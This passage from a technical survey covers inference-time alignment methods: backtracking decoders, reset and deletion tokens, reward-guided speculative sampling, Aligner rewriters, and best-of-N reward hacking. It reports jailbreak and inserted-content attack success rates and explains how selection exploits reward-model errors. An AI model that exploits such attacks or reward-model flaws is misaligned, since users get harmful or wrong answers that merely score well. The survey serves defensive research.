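To test VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced strings of 32 square and round brackets. The training strings contained mostly square brackets, so the model made more mistakes after a prefix of 16 round ones. They then trained a value function on 10,000 completions of such a prefix and compared VGB with best-of-N and rejection sampling applied to blocks of tokens. With about the same number of calls to the base model, no setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety of completions.

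In the other main test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The experiment compared VGB with one-way sampling guided by the same value function, and measured how closely each method's distribution of test cases matched the target. A program checked the final answers, so both methods returned only valid test cases. VGB came closer to the target on test case length, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for one-way sampling. It did slightly worse on the types of object in the test cases, but the difference was smaller than the standard error. The two methods produced about the same share of distinct test cases.

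VGB can also reduce the distortion that token filters cause. The researchers asked for 32-token sentences without the letter "e" and replaced the trained value function with a simple rule. The rule gives a prefix zero value if it contains an "e", and otherwise a value that increases with its length. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of an ordinary token filter across a wide range of settings for this rule.

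To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished response, which the theorems don't allow for. In the flight example, stopping there would give the sympathetic opening a share of 58%, down from 73% with one-way sampling but still far above the target of 32%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output, and say that VGB's benefits mostly require extra computation. None of the tests used a reward model trained on human preferences.

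### RAIN: rewinding within a search

An older method gives up VGB's guarantee and needs no trained value function. In RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), which Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, describe, the language model evaluates its own text. The decoder chooses each segment by searching ahead:

1. Generate several candidate segments from the accepted text.
2. Follow the most promising path through the candidates and their continuations.
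3. At the end of the path, prompt the model to classify the response so far as harmful (−1) or harmless (+1). Do this twice with the order of the options swapped, and average the results.
4. Update the average score of every segment on the path, and partly update similar segments elsewhere.
5. Add new continuations, go back to the accepted text and search again.
6. When the most-visited candidate scores well enough or the search reaches its limit, accept that candidate and start on the next segment.

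To choose a path, the decoder adds an exploration bonus to each segment's average score $v$. With $p$ for the base model's probability for the segment, $n$ for the number of visits to it and $N$ for the total visits to it and its alternatives, it follows the segment with the highest

$$v + 2p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on the first segment that scores well.

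RAIN goes back many times during a search, but once it accepts a segment, it never returns to it. Like one-way filtering, it therefore can't undo a sentence that looks harmless until several segments later, though looking ahead during the search makes this problem less likely.

On HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 judged 82.2% of LLaMA-30B's ordinary responses harmless, compared with 97.0% with RAIN. Generating 500 complete responses and keeping the one the model rated best reached only 88.1%. RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation. Human raters found 89.5% of LLaMA-2-13B's responses harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it. Human ratings are stronger evidence than a reward model's scores, although there were only ten raters.

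### REWIND: going back to where uncertainty rose

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model's uncertainty, rather than a judgement of the text, to decide where to go back. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to generate 20 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH500. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of the problems. The average token entropy was higher in the wrong answers for 88% of these problems, and about 112% higher on average.

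Entropy may peak only after an earlier choice has already led the solution astray. REWIND therefore looks for the start of the trouble:

1. Find the token position with the highest entropy.
2. Among that position and the five before it, find where entropy rose most from one token to the next.
3. Move back to the nearest punctuation mark or other boundary within the previous 10 tokens, if there is one.
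4. Delete everything after that point and generate it again.
5. Compare the old and new endings using the model's own token probabilities. Keep the new ending if it scores at least as high, and otherwise keep it with a probability that falls as the gap grows.

The last step resembles the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by proposing changes and accepting some of them. An exact version would also account for how likely that cut point is to be chosen in the old text and in the new one. REWIND leaves this out, so it has no guarantee like VGB's.

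Ding and colleagues added REWIND to an existing method that writes the answer in blocks and tries 10 regenerations from random points per block. REWIND makes one more attempt per block. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with different choices for that extra attempt:

| Extra regeneration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only the 10 random ones | 72.6 |
| From a random boundary | 73.2 |
| From a boundary before the entropy peak | 74.2 |
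| From the largest rise in entropy, ignoring boundaries | 75.0 |
| From a boundary before a random point near the peak | 75.2 |
| From a boundary before the largest rise (REWIND) | 77.6 |

The 5-point gain over the existing method includes the effect of an extra attempt. Comparing the rule for choosing a cut point with a random choice near the peak is a fairer test, and it shows a gain of 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500. Moving back to a boundary mattered about as much, since accuracy was 2.6 points lower when the decoder cut exactly at the largest rise in entropy. REWIND generated about nine times as many tokens as a single answer, nearly all of them for the random regenerations that the existing method also uses.

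These tests measure reasoning, not human preferences. A wrong calculation may leave the model uncertain about what comes next, but a model can be confident while writing a rude or misleading sentence. The final comparison doesn't measure preferences either, since it favours text to which the base model assigns high probability.

### Training a model to start again

Another approach is to train the language model itself to signal when to discard its text. Unlike the other methods here, this changes the model's weights, but the correction still happens during generation.

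Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave the model a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, which may help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

In the first stage of training, the researchers used a safety classifier to find unsafe beginnings of responses, then trained the model to follow them with the reset token and a safe answer. They didn't train it to produce the unsafe beginnings. In the second stage, they used DPO with two kinds of preference pairs. In one, the preferred response had an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response was the complete unsafe one. In the other, the preferred response was safe, and the rejected one reset needlessly and then became unsafe.

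On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 5.2% of the time after ordinary training and 1.5% after reset training. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1% for the ordinary model, which doesn't match its detailed results.) For Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The second training stage was essential, because after the first, Llama used the reset token on only 0.2% of prompts.

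After both stages, Llama reset on 49.9% of the prompts, about ten times the rate at which the ordinary model gave unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets discard safe text. On these prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and cut throughput by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

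The improvement was larger when the models sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of always choosing the most probable token. Unsafe responses rose to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama but only to 2.8% for the reset-trained one. Deliberate attacks also succeeded less often after reset training. However, one kind of attack that uses long prompts unlike the training data still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

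### Deleting only the last few tokens

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that starting again is wasteful when a long response contains one bad phrase, and proposes going back to any point in the text instead. The model repeats the harmful passage and then writes a replacement, which also takes extra tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter signal. The model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues writing. If a response to the flight question ended with a six-token insult, the model would signal the deletion of six tokens and continue from the polite text before the insult. Software removes the insult from the output, but it stays in the model's context, as with resets. On average, this method used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than repeating and replacing the passage.

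To teach the signal, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers and trained the model to delete them and continue with the original text. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. A second language model, the critic, looked for violations, and each response earned a reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response with no deletion | +1 |
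| Left a violation in place | −1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should delete a passage. Suppose a passage is a violation with probability $p$, the rest of the response is safe, and the model always continues well after deleting a violation. Deleting the passage earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average and keeping it earns $1 - 2p$, so deletion is better when $p$ is above about 0.43. If the continuation is always bad, the threshold rises to 0.65.

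Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. They also tested attacks that insert harmful content after a harmless beginning. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the models:

| Training | Harmful requests (%) | Inserted content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28 | 68–81 |
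| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25 | 61–72 |
| Supervised deletion training only | 14–17 | 3–6 |
| Deletion training and reinforcement learning | 1–2 | 3–7 |

Supervised training was enough to handle inserted content, possibly because its examples also contain harmful passages inserted into good text. On ordinary harmful requests, where the model has to recognise violations in its own writing, the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

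Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid violations in the first place, but their ablation gives this limited support. When they stopped one trained model from using the deletion signal, its attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without deletion. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from deleting harmful text after the model has written it.

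Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 points. This suggests that the training left those abilities intact, but the tests don't directly measure how often the model deletes acceptable text in conversation.

### When the decision to go back is wrong

A decoder can go back when the text was fine, or fail to go back when it wasn't. The consequences depend on what triggers the decision:

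| Method | Basis for going back | If the text was fine | If the problem goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGB | Estimated values and chance | Extra steps | Extra steps, provided the final reward is right |
| RAIN | The model's verdict on its own text | Loses a good segment | The segment becomes permanent |
| REWIND | A rise in uncertainty | May replace a correct ending | The error stays |
| Reset token | A signal learned in training | Discards a good response | The harmful text stays |
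| Deletion signal | A signal learned in training | Deletes a good passage | The harmful text stays |

VGB tolerates errors in its value function best, but they still slow it down. The theorem's factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ allows for 16 times as many steps if the values are wrong by a factor of 2, and 10,000 times as many if they are wrong by a factor of 10. An error in the final reward is more serious because extra computation then brings the output closer to the wrong target.

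RAIN depends on how well the language model can judge its own output. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B classified responses as harmful or harmless with 52% accuracy, close to guessing, while LLaMA-30B reached 81% and LLaMA-2-70B reached 98%. RAIN raised the share of harmless responses by 15 percentage points for LLaMA-30B but only 5 for LLaMA-7B. Even a model with high average accuracy will probably approve a false statement in its own output if it learned that statement as fact.

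Compared with random regeneration alone, REWIND corrected an average of 46 answers per run on MATH500 but spoiled 21 that had been right. In 7.6% of all problems, the model was wrong without any clear rise in entropy, so there was nothing to trigger a useful correction. In another 14.8%, REWIND found a suspicious point but regeneration failed to fix the answer.

A poor judge can also make the output worse than no guidance would. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example about dictionary guide words, the words at the top of a page that show which entries it contains. The base model's most common answer was correct, but the scoring model gave higher scores to solutions that confused guide words with words of related meaning, and its guidance led to the wrong answer.

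With trained deletion, the critic's mistakes affect training rather than generation. Sel and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a weaker critic, which was right on 82% of a set of 100 examples, compared with about 98% for the original. The attack success rate on harmful requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%. Scattered mistakes can average out over many training responses, but if the critic consistently missed one kind of harm, the model would learn to leave that harm in place.

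## Replacing rejected text with a second model's text

After rejecting text, a decoder usually asks the same base model to try again, which helps little if that model rarely writes anything better. It can instead take the replacement from another source. The best-understood way to do this is speculative sampling, a technique from 2023 for speeding up large models. It ignores preferences, but its correction step is exact, and several later methods adapt it to follow a reward. (Speculative Rejection, despite its name, has no second language model and only prunes candidates.)

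### Speculative sampling

A large language model needs a separate run for each token it writes, but it can compute its probabilities for several existing tokens in a single run. Speculative sampling therefore has a small draft model write ahead, and the large model checks the result. Let $p$ be the large model's next-token distribution and $q$ the draft model's. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) sets out one round as follows:

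1. Draw $K$ tokens from the draft model, one after another.
2. Run the large model once to get $p$ at every position.
3. From left to right, accept each token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.
4. At the first rejection, discard that token and everything after it. Draw one replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$.
5. If every token passes, draw one extra token from the large model.

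Each round adds between 1 and $K+1$ tokens for one run of the large model.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | p | q | Acceptance probability | From accepted drafts | From replacements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes tokens 2 and 3 too often, and the decoder rejects exactly the excess, which is 30% of all drafts. Only token 1 has a positive $p - q$, so every replacement is token 1. This adds the missing 0.3 to token 1's probability, so the output follows $p$.

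The same argument works for any $p$ and $q$. Accepted drafts contribute $q \min(1, p/q) = \min(p, q)$ to each token's probability. The decoder rejects a draft with probability $1 - \sum \min(p,q)$, which equals $\sum \max(0, p-q)$. That sum is also the normalising constant of the residual distribution, so it cancels, and replacements contribute $\max(0, p-q)$. Adding the two contributions gives $p$. A poor draft model therefore makes generation slower but doesn't change the output distribution.

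This result depends on the residual distribution. Redrawing from $p$ after a rejection would give token 1 a probability of only 0.35 in the example. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), this approximation is still widely used because the exact method has to keep both distributions at each position.

The rejected share is the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, so the acceptance probability is one minus that distance (*When Is a Draft Accepted?*, 2026). Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* that no rule of this kind can reject fewer drafts on average and still reproduce $p$. For a single token, this is because the decoder can't accept a token more often than the draft model proposes it, or output it more often than $p$ allows, so accepted drafts can contribute at most $\min(p, q)$.

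Reducing rejections requires either several drafts in parallel or some distortion of the output. Yin and colleagues show that the trade-off between rejections and distortion is linear. In the example, a rule that rejected only 10% of drafts would leave the output at least 0.2 away from $p$.

### Adding preferences

Speculative sampling reproduces the large model's output distribution, including its faults. Three methods from 2025 change the acceptance rule, the draft model or the choice among drafts so that rewards affect the output.

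Suppose the three tokens in the example are instead three possible next sentences, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The large model is now the base model. With $\beta = 0.2$, the methods give:

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Draft model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Target distribution | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding, threshold 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
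| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Guided speculative inference, many drafts, no threshold | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

### Reward-guided speculative decoding

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probability check with a reward check. In this method, called RSD, the draft model writes one reasoning step, up to the next blank line, and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. RSD keeps the step if it scores at least 0.7. Otherwise, the large model writes a new one.

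For a step $y$, the output distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{RSD}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[r(y) \ge \delta]\, q(y) + \nu\, p(y)$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold and $\nu$ is the probability that the draft fails. In the example, A and B pass and C fails, so $\nu$ is 0.3. C still appears 6% of the time because the decoder doesn't check the large model's replacement.

This mixture differs from the target distribution because a sentence that passes keeps the draft model's probability, which is why B ends up ahead of A. RSD can still earn a higher average reward than the large model, 0.81 compared with 0.75 in this example, because it keeps only the draft model's better sentences. Liao and colleagues prove that a hard threshold gives the highest reward for a given limit on calls to the large model. However, they guarantee only that RSD's average reward is no lower than the draft model's, provided the large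 model's average is also no lower than the draft model's.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tests of mathematics and science. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters. Best-of-N used the draft model, with 64 candidates in the 72B row and 16 in the others.

| Draft and large model | Large model alone | Speculative sampling | Best-of-N | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
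| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

Speculative sampling should match the large model exactly, and Liao and colleagues attribute its small shortfall to rounding errors. RSD's advantage over the large model is about as small, so its saving in computation is the stronger argument for it. On MATH500, the 7B and 72B pair reached 88.0% with nearly 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than the large model alone, which reached 85.6%.

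RSD did worse on general instructions, the only test close to human preferences. This test used a 1B Llama draft model, an 8B large model, and an ordinary reward model instead of a process reward model. RSD won 18.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the large model alone won 24.5% and the draft model alone won 7.1%. Liao and colleagues used a threshold of 0 with little tuning. A fixed threshold also suits an ordinary reward model poorly, because the reward model's zero point can vary between prompts.

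*Arbitrage* (2025) raises another objection to a fixed threshold. A low score triggers the large model even when that model is unlikely to write a better step, as may happen on a problem too hard for both models. The paper proposes switching only when the large model's expected advantage justifies it.

### Reward-shifted speculative sampling

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs no reward model during generation. It trains the small draft model on preferences with DPO and leaves the large model unchanged. The trained draft model, $q_r$, should approximate $q \exp(r/\beta)$, where $q$ is the draft model before DPO.

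Ordinary speculative sampling would undo the effect of aligning the draft model, because it corrects every draft back to the large model's distribution. It would also be slow, because the large model rejects more of an aligned draft model's text. Aligning the draft model lowered the acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.42 to 0.13 for OPT-13B.

The modified method, SSS, draws tokens from $q_r$ but accepts them with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $q$ is the draft model before DPO. After a rejection, it draws from a distribution proportional to $\max(0,\ q_r(p/q - 1))$. The method uses $p/q$ because the target and the aligned draft model both contain the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, which cancels from their ratio.

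Li and colleagues claim that SSS reproduces the target distribution exactly, but their proof omits the constants that make probabilities sum to 1. The correct ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[\exp(r/\beta)]}{\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(r/\beta)]}$$

In the example, the second factor is 0.75. Without it, SSS accepts B too often and gives it a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.26, even with a perfectly aligned draft model. Working token by token adds another mismatch, because the aligned draft model's probabilities reflect how the small model would finish each response, while the target depends on how the large model would.

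The tests used HH-RLHF prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Each cell gives the average reward from a separate, larger reward model, followed by seconds per response. Best-of-N used 10 candidates for Llama and 5 for the OPT models.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 5.63 / 6.5 | 3.21 / 5.5 | 3.13 / 9.5 |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 / 58.0 | 3.28 / 22.7 | 3.49 / 69.4 |
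| CARDS | 6.41 / 45.7 | 2.93 / 12.9 | 3.35 / 50.1 |
| Speculative sampling | 5.74 / 7.6 | 2.00 / 3.1 | 3.85 / 14.9 |
| SSS | 6.14 / 10.7 | 3.88 / 7.8 | 4.06 / 13.6 |

SSS was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-N, though slower than the large model alone. The rewards are harder to interpret because speculative sampling, which should score the same as the large model, scored 1.21 lower on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B. SSS's improvements over the large model, between 0.51 and 0.93, are no larger than these unexplained differences, and they come from a single run.

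It is also unclear how well the draft models had learned the preferences. DPO lowered the average reward of two of the three, and their implied rewards ranked the preferred response higher only 43% to 62% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a well-aligned draft model and that this alignment is hard to verify. They got the best results by raising $q_r$ in the replacement rule to a power below 0.5, but their theorem requires a power of 1.

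SSS also scored higher than versions of the large model trained with DPO (4.85) and RLHF (5.62). But the Llama model scored 5.63 without either kind of training, so these were weak baselines. A higher reward also doesn't show that SSS is closer to the target distribution, because the target limits divergence from the base model as well.

### Guided speculative inference

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, combine drafts with soft best-of-N. For each reasoning step, their method, GSI, works as follows:

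1. The draft model writes $n$ candidate steps.
2. A process reward model scores each one, and the large model computes its probability.
3. The decoder calculates a tilted reward for each candidate, $\tilde r = r + \beta \log(p/q)$.
4. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$.
5. If the chosen candidate's tilted reward is at least 0.5, it joins the response. Otherwise the large model writes $n$ candidates, and the decoder chooses among them by soft best-of-N with the ordinary reward.

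The weight in step 4 is $(p/q)\exp(r/\beta)$. The draft model generates candidates in proportion to $q$, so multiplying by this weight gives $p \exp(r/\beta)$, the target distribution for that step. The likelihood ratio $p/q$ removes the draft model's bias towards B, which RSD leaves in place. But with only one candidate and no threshold, GSI would return the draft model's sentence whatever its weight.

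A theorem gives a number of candidates that is enough to bring the KL divergence below a chosen limit when the decoder skips step 5. This number grows with $\exp(2r_{\max}/\beta)$ and with the mismatch between the two models. The experiments used $\beta = 0.05$ (reported in the paper as its inverse, 20) and rewards between 0 and 1. With these values and a limit of 0.7, the number would be about $2 \times 10^{17}$ even if the two models were identical. The experiments used at most 256 candidates, so the evidence that GSI works at these settings is experimental.

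The guarantee also holds for only one step at a time. To follow the target over a whole response, the method would have to use $\beta \log V$ instead of the process reward model's score.

On five sets of reasoning problems, GSI was more accurate than RSD and than soft best-of-N with the draft model. It usually came close to soft best-of-N with the large model and sometimes beat it. Replacing low-scoring drafts improved accuracy, but by less as $n$ grew. The table shows speeds for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and 16 candidates per step. The last column is the product of the two before it.

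| Method | Drafts accepted (%) | Seconds per step | Steps per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-16, draft model | – | 1.01 | 26.1 | 26 |
| RSD | 98.2 | 0.96 | 29.0 | 28 |
| GSI | 91.5 | 1.21 | 27.5 | 33 |
| Soft best-of-16, large model | – | 1.82 | 24.8 | 45 |

GSI took about a quarter less time than the large model, and its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. RSD was faster, but it accepted nearly every draft, so its accuracy was close to the draft model's. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model took up much of GSI's running time, and Geuter and colleagues expect a smaller one to save more time.

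The likelihood ratio can also cause unnecessary replacements. In one published example, GSI wasted time by rejecting correct mathematical steps because the large model would have worded them very differently. When used to match preferences, GSI could discard a polite sentence merely because the large model has a different style.

### Rewriting a finished answer

A draft-and-check decoder replaces a rejected step without using its content. A rewriter instead reads the flawed text and edits it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small language models to do this for finished answers. Aligner receives the question $x$ and the original answer $y_o$ and writes a corrected answer $y_c$. Training minimises

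$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that Aligner gives to the correction.

The training data contained about 50,000 answers from open models. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised these for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and kept answers that were already good. Aligner first learned to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. It has no explicit acceptance rule, so it in effect accepts an answer by copying it.

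Aligner needs only the original text, which makes it usable with closed models. The rewritten answers don't follow the target distribution, and their probabilities depend on both models:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y_o} \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y_o \mid x)$$

Aligner can therefore return an answer that the base model would almost never write. This overcomes the coverage problem that limits rejection, but it also removes the protection of choosing only from text the base model wrote.

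Ji and colleagues tested the same rewriters on 11 base models. The table gives the reported improvement, in percent, for some of these models with the 7B Aligner. TruthfulQA tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods.

| Base model | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 |
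| Alpaca-7B | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 |

The improvement was largest for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and small or negative for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had been safety-trained. The paper's abstract gives an average helpfulness improvement of 68.9%, but its results section gives 21.9%. The 21.9% matches the average of the two helpfulness columns here, while the 68.9% matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and dialogue summaries.

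A strong base model may not need a separate rewriter to become more helpful. Helpfulness rose by 26.6% when GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, and by 17.5% when Aligner rewrote them. Harmlessness rose more with Aligner, by 26.9% compared with 15.3% for self-revision.

### Correcting each sentence during generation

Aligner can't begin until the original answer is complete. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, a small corrector copies or rewrites it, and the base model continues from the result. If the base model wrongly writes that a flight ticket is non-refundable, the corrector can fix the mistake before later sentences build on it.

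The first text reached the user in about a tenth of the time that Aligner took, and each token took 20% less time. In mathematics, a corrector with 8 billion parameters improved Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points. A corrector with 70 billion parameters did about as well after 15 rounds, which suggests that most of the ability comes from the base model.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are less consistent. A corrector with 2 billion parameters edited Llama2-70B-Chat's responses, and GPT-4 compared them with the originals. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of comparisons:

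| Correction rounds | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 41.2 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −29.2 | 9.7 | −23.1 | 36.0 | 22.2 |

Lou and colleagues attribute the later fall in helpfulness to excessive length. They also describe the evaluation as unstable, which may explain why harmlessness dropped by 33 points between the third and fourth rounds. The headline improvements of 41.2% and 36.0% both come from the seventh round. Helpfulness was highest after the third round, but harmlessness had improved little at that point.

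The paper compares these results with scores of 21.3 and 7.2 for Aligner. Ji and colleagues report the same scores for the 2B Aligner on HarmfulQA, but the Stream Aligner tests used other prompts, so the two methods may have been tested on different questions.

### What a rewriter can get wrong

A rewriter can introduce errors. Suppose the base model writes, "You can get a refund within seven days, unless you booked through an agent." A rewriter might produce, "Good news! You can get a refund within seven days." The new sentence is friendlier but omits the exception, so it is wrong for customers who booked through an agent. A judge that compares tone or harmlessness could still prefer it.

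In a streaming system, the base model then continues from the altered sentence and may write that the customer should expect the money. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that small correctors have trouble with very difficult inputs unlike their training data. On those inputs, a larger base model is most likely to have information that the corrector lacks.

The published tests give only indirect evidence of such losses. Ji and colleagues conclude from TruthfulQA that Aligner doesn't add false information, although GPT-4's score fell by 0.2% to 1.2% with all three sizes of Aligner. TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether a rewritten answer keeps the original's conditions, numbers and exceptions.

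A rewriter also learns the tendencies of the person or model that wrote its training corrections. If GPT-4's revisions tend to be longer or more cautious, the rewriter will probably make every base model's answers longer or more cautious too. It has no $\beta$ to limit how far its output moves from the original answer. However, Ji and colleagues found that adding a particular vector to Aligner's activations changed the amount of editing almost linearly, from near-copying to heavy rewriting. This method requires access to Aligner's internal state and doesn't check whether the edits are right.

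A decoder could compare each rewrite with the original and keep the better one, but neither Aligner nor Stream Aligner does this. A reward model could detect rewrites that are ruder or less relevant. It would detect the missing exception about travel agents only if it scored the rewrite lower for omitting that detail.

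## When stricter filtering makes responses worse

A reward model may give its highest score to an answer that is wrong because it omits an exception. Even if such answers are rare among the base model's responses, they can be common in the filtered output, because selecting for high scores also selects for text that the reward model overrates. Filtering can therefore cause this kind of reward hacking without any further training.

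### How selection finds the mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a base model's responses correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are bad responses with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever at least one of its $N$ candidates is bad, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. Otherwise it returns the best of $N$ ordinary responses, whose average true reward is $N/(N+1)$.

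| N | Chance of returning a bad response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Filtering helps until the number of candidates, $N$, is about 10 and then does harm. With 256 candidates, the average score from the reward model is almost perfect, but users would be much better off with a single unfiltered response. Yet the reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

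Even with exact sampling from the target distribution, bad responses make up 9% of the output at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50% at $\beta = 0.01$.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most, and so pays too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring response is often one whose reward-model score is too high.

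### The rise and fall in real models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. As selection by the trained models became stricter, the score from the stand-in first rose and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the stand-in's score rose and then fell as $N$ grew. In others, the trained reward model's scores matched the stand-in's so poorly that any filtering made the output worse.

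Lin and Zhang found the same pattern in 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a recent, highly rated reward model. As they increased the number of best-of-N candidates from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. The decline didn't erase the whole benefit, since best-of-64 was still clearly more accurate than no filtering in their main test. Their own method, GGRO, improved steadily with more computation, but they tested it with at most eight refinement steps, a much narrower search.

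### What coverage has to do with it

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of the reward model's error and the base model's coverage. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model's score. The error, $\varepsilon^2$, is the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2$ over the base model's responses. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average-case coverage coefficient of a distribution $\pi$, the mean of $\pi/\pi_{\text{base}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Then

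$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|\,\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A reward model that is accurate on the base model's typical responses can therefore be very inaccurate on filtered ones, if filtering changes the output enough. Best-of-N can't return any response more than $N$ times as often as the base model writes it, so its coefficient is at most $N$ and its average error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. In the 1% example, where $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, the limit on the average error is 0.2 with 4 candidates, 0.8 with 64, and 1 with 100, which is the largest error possible.

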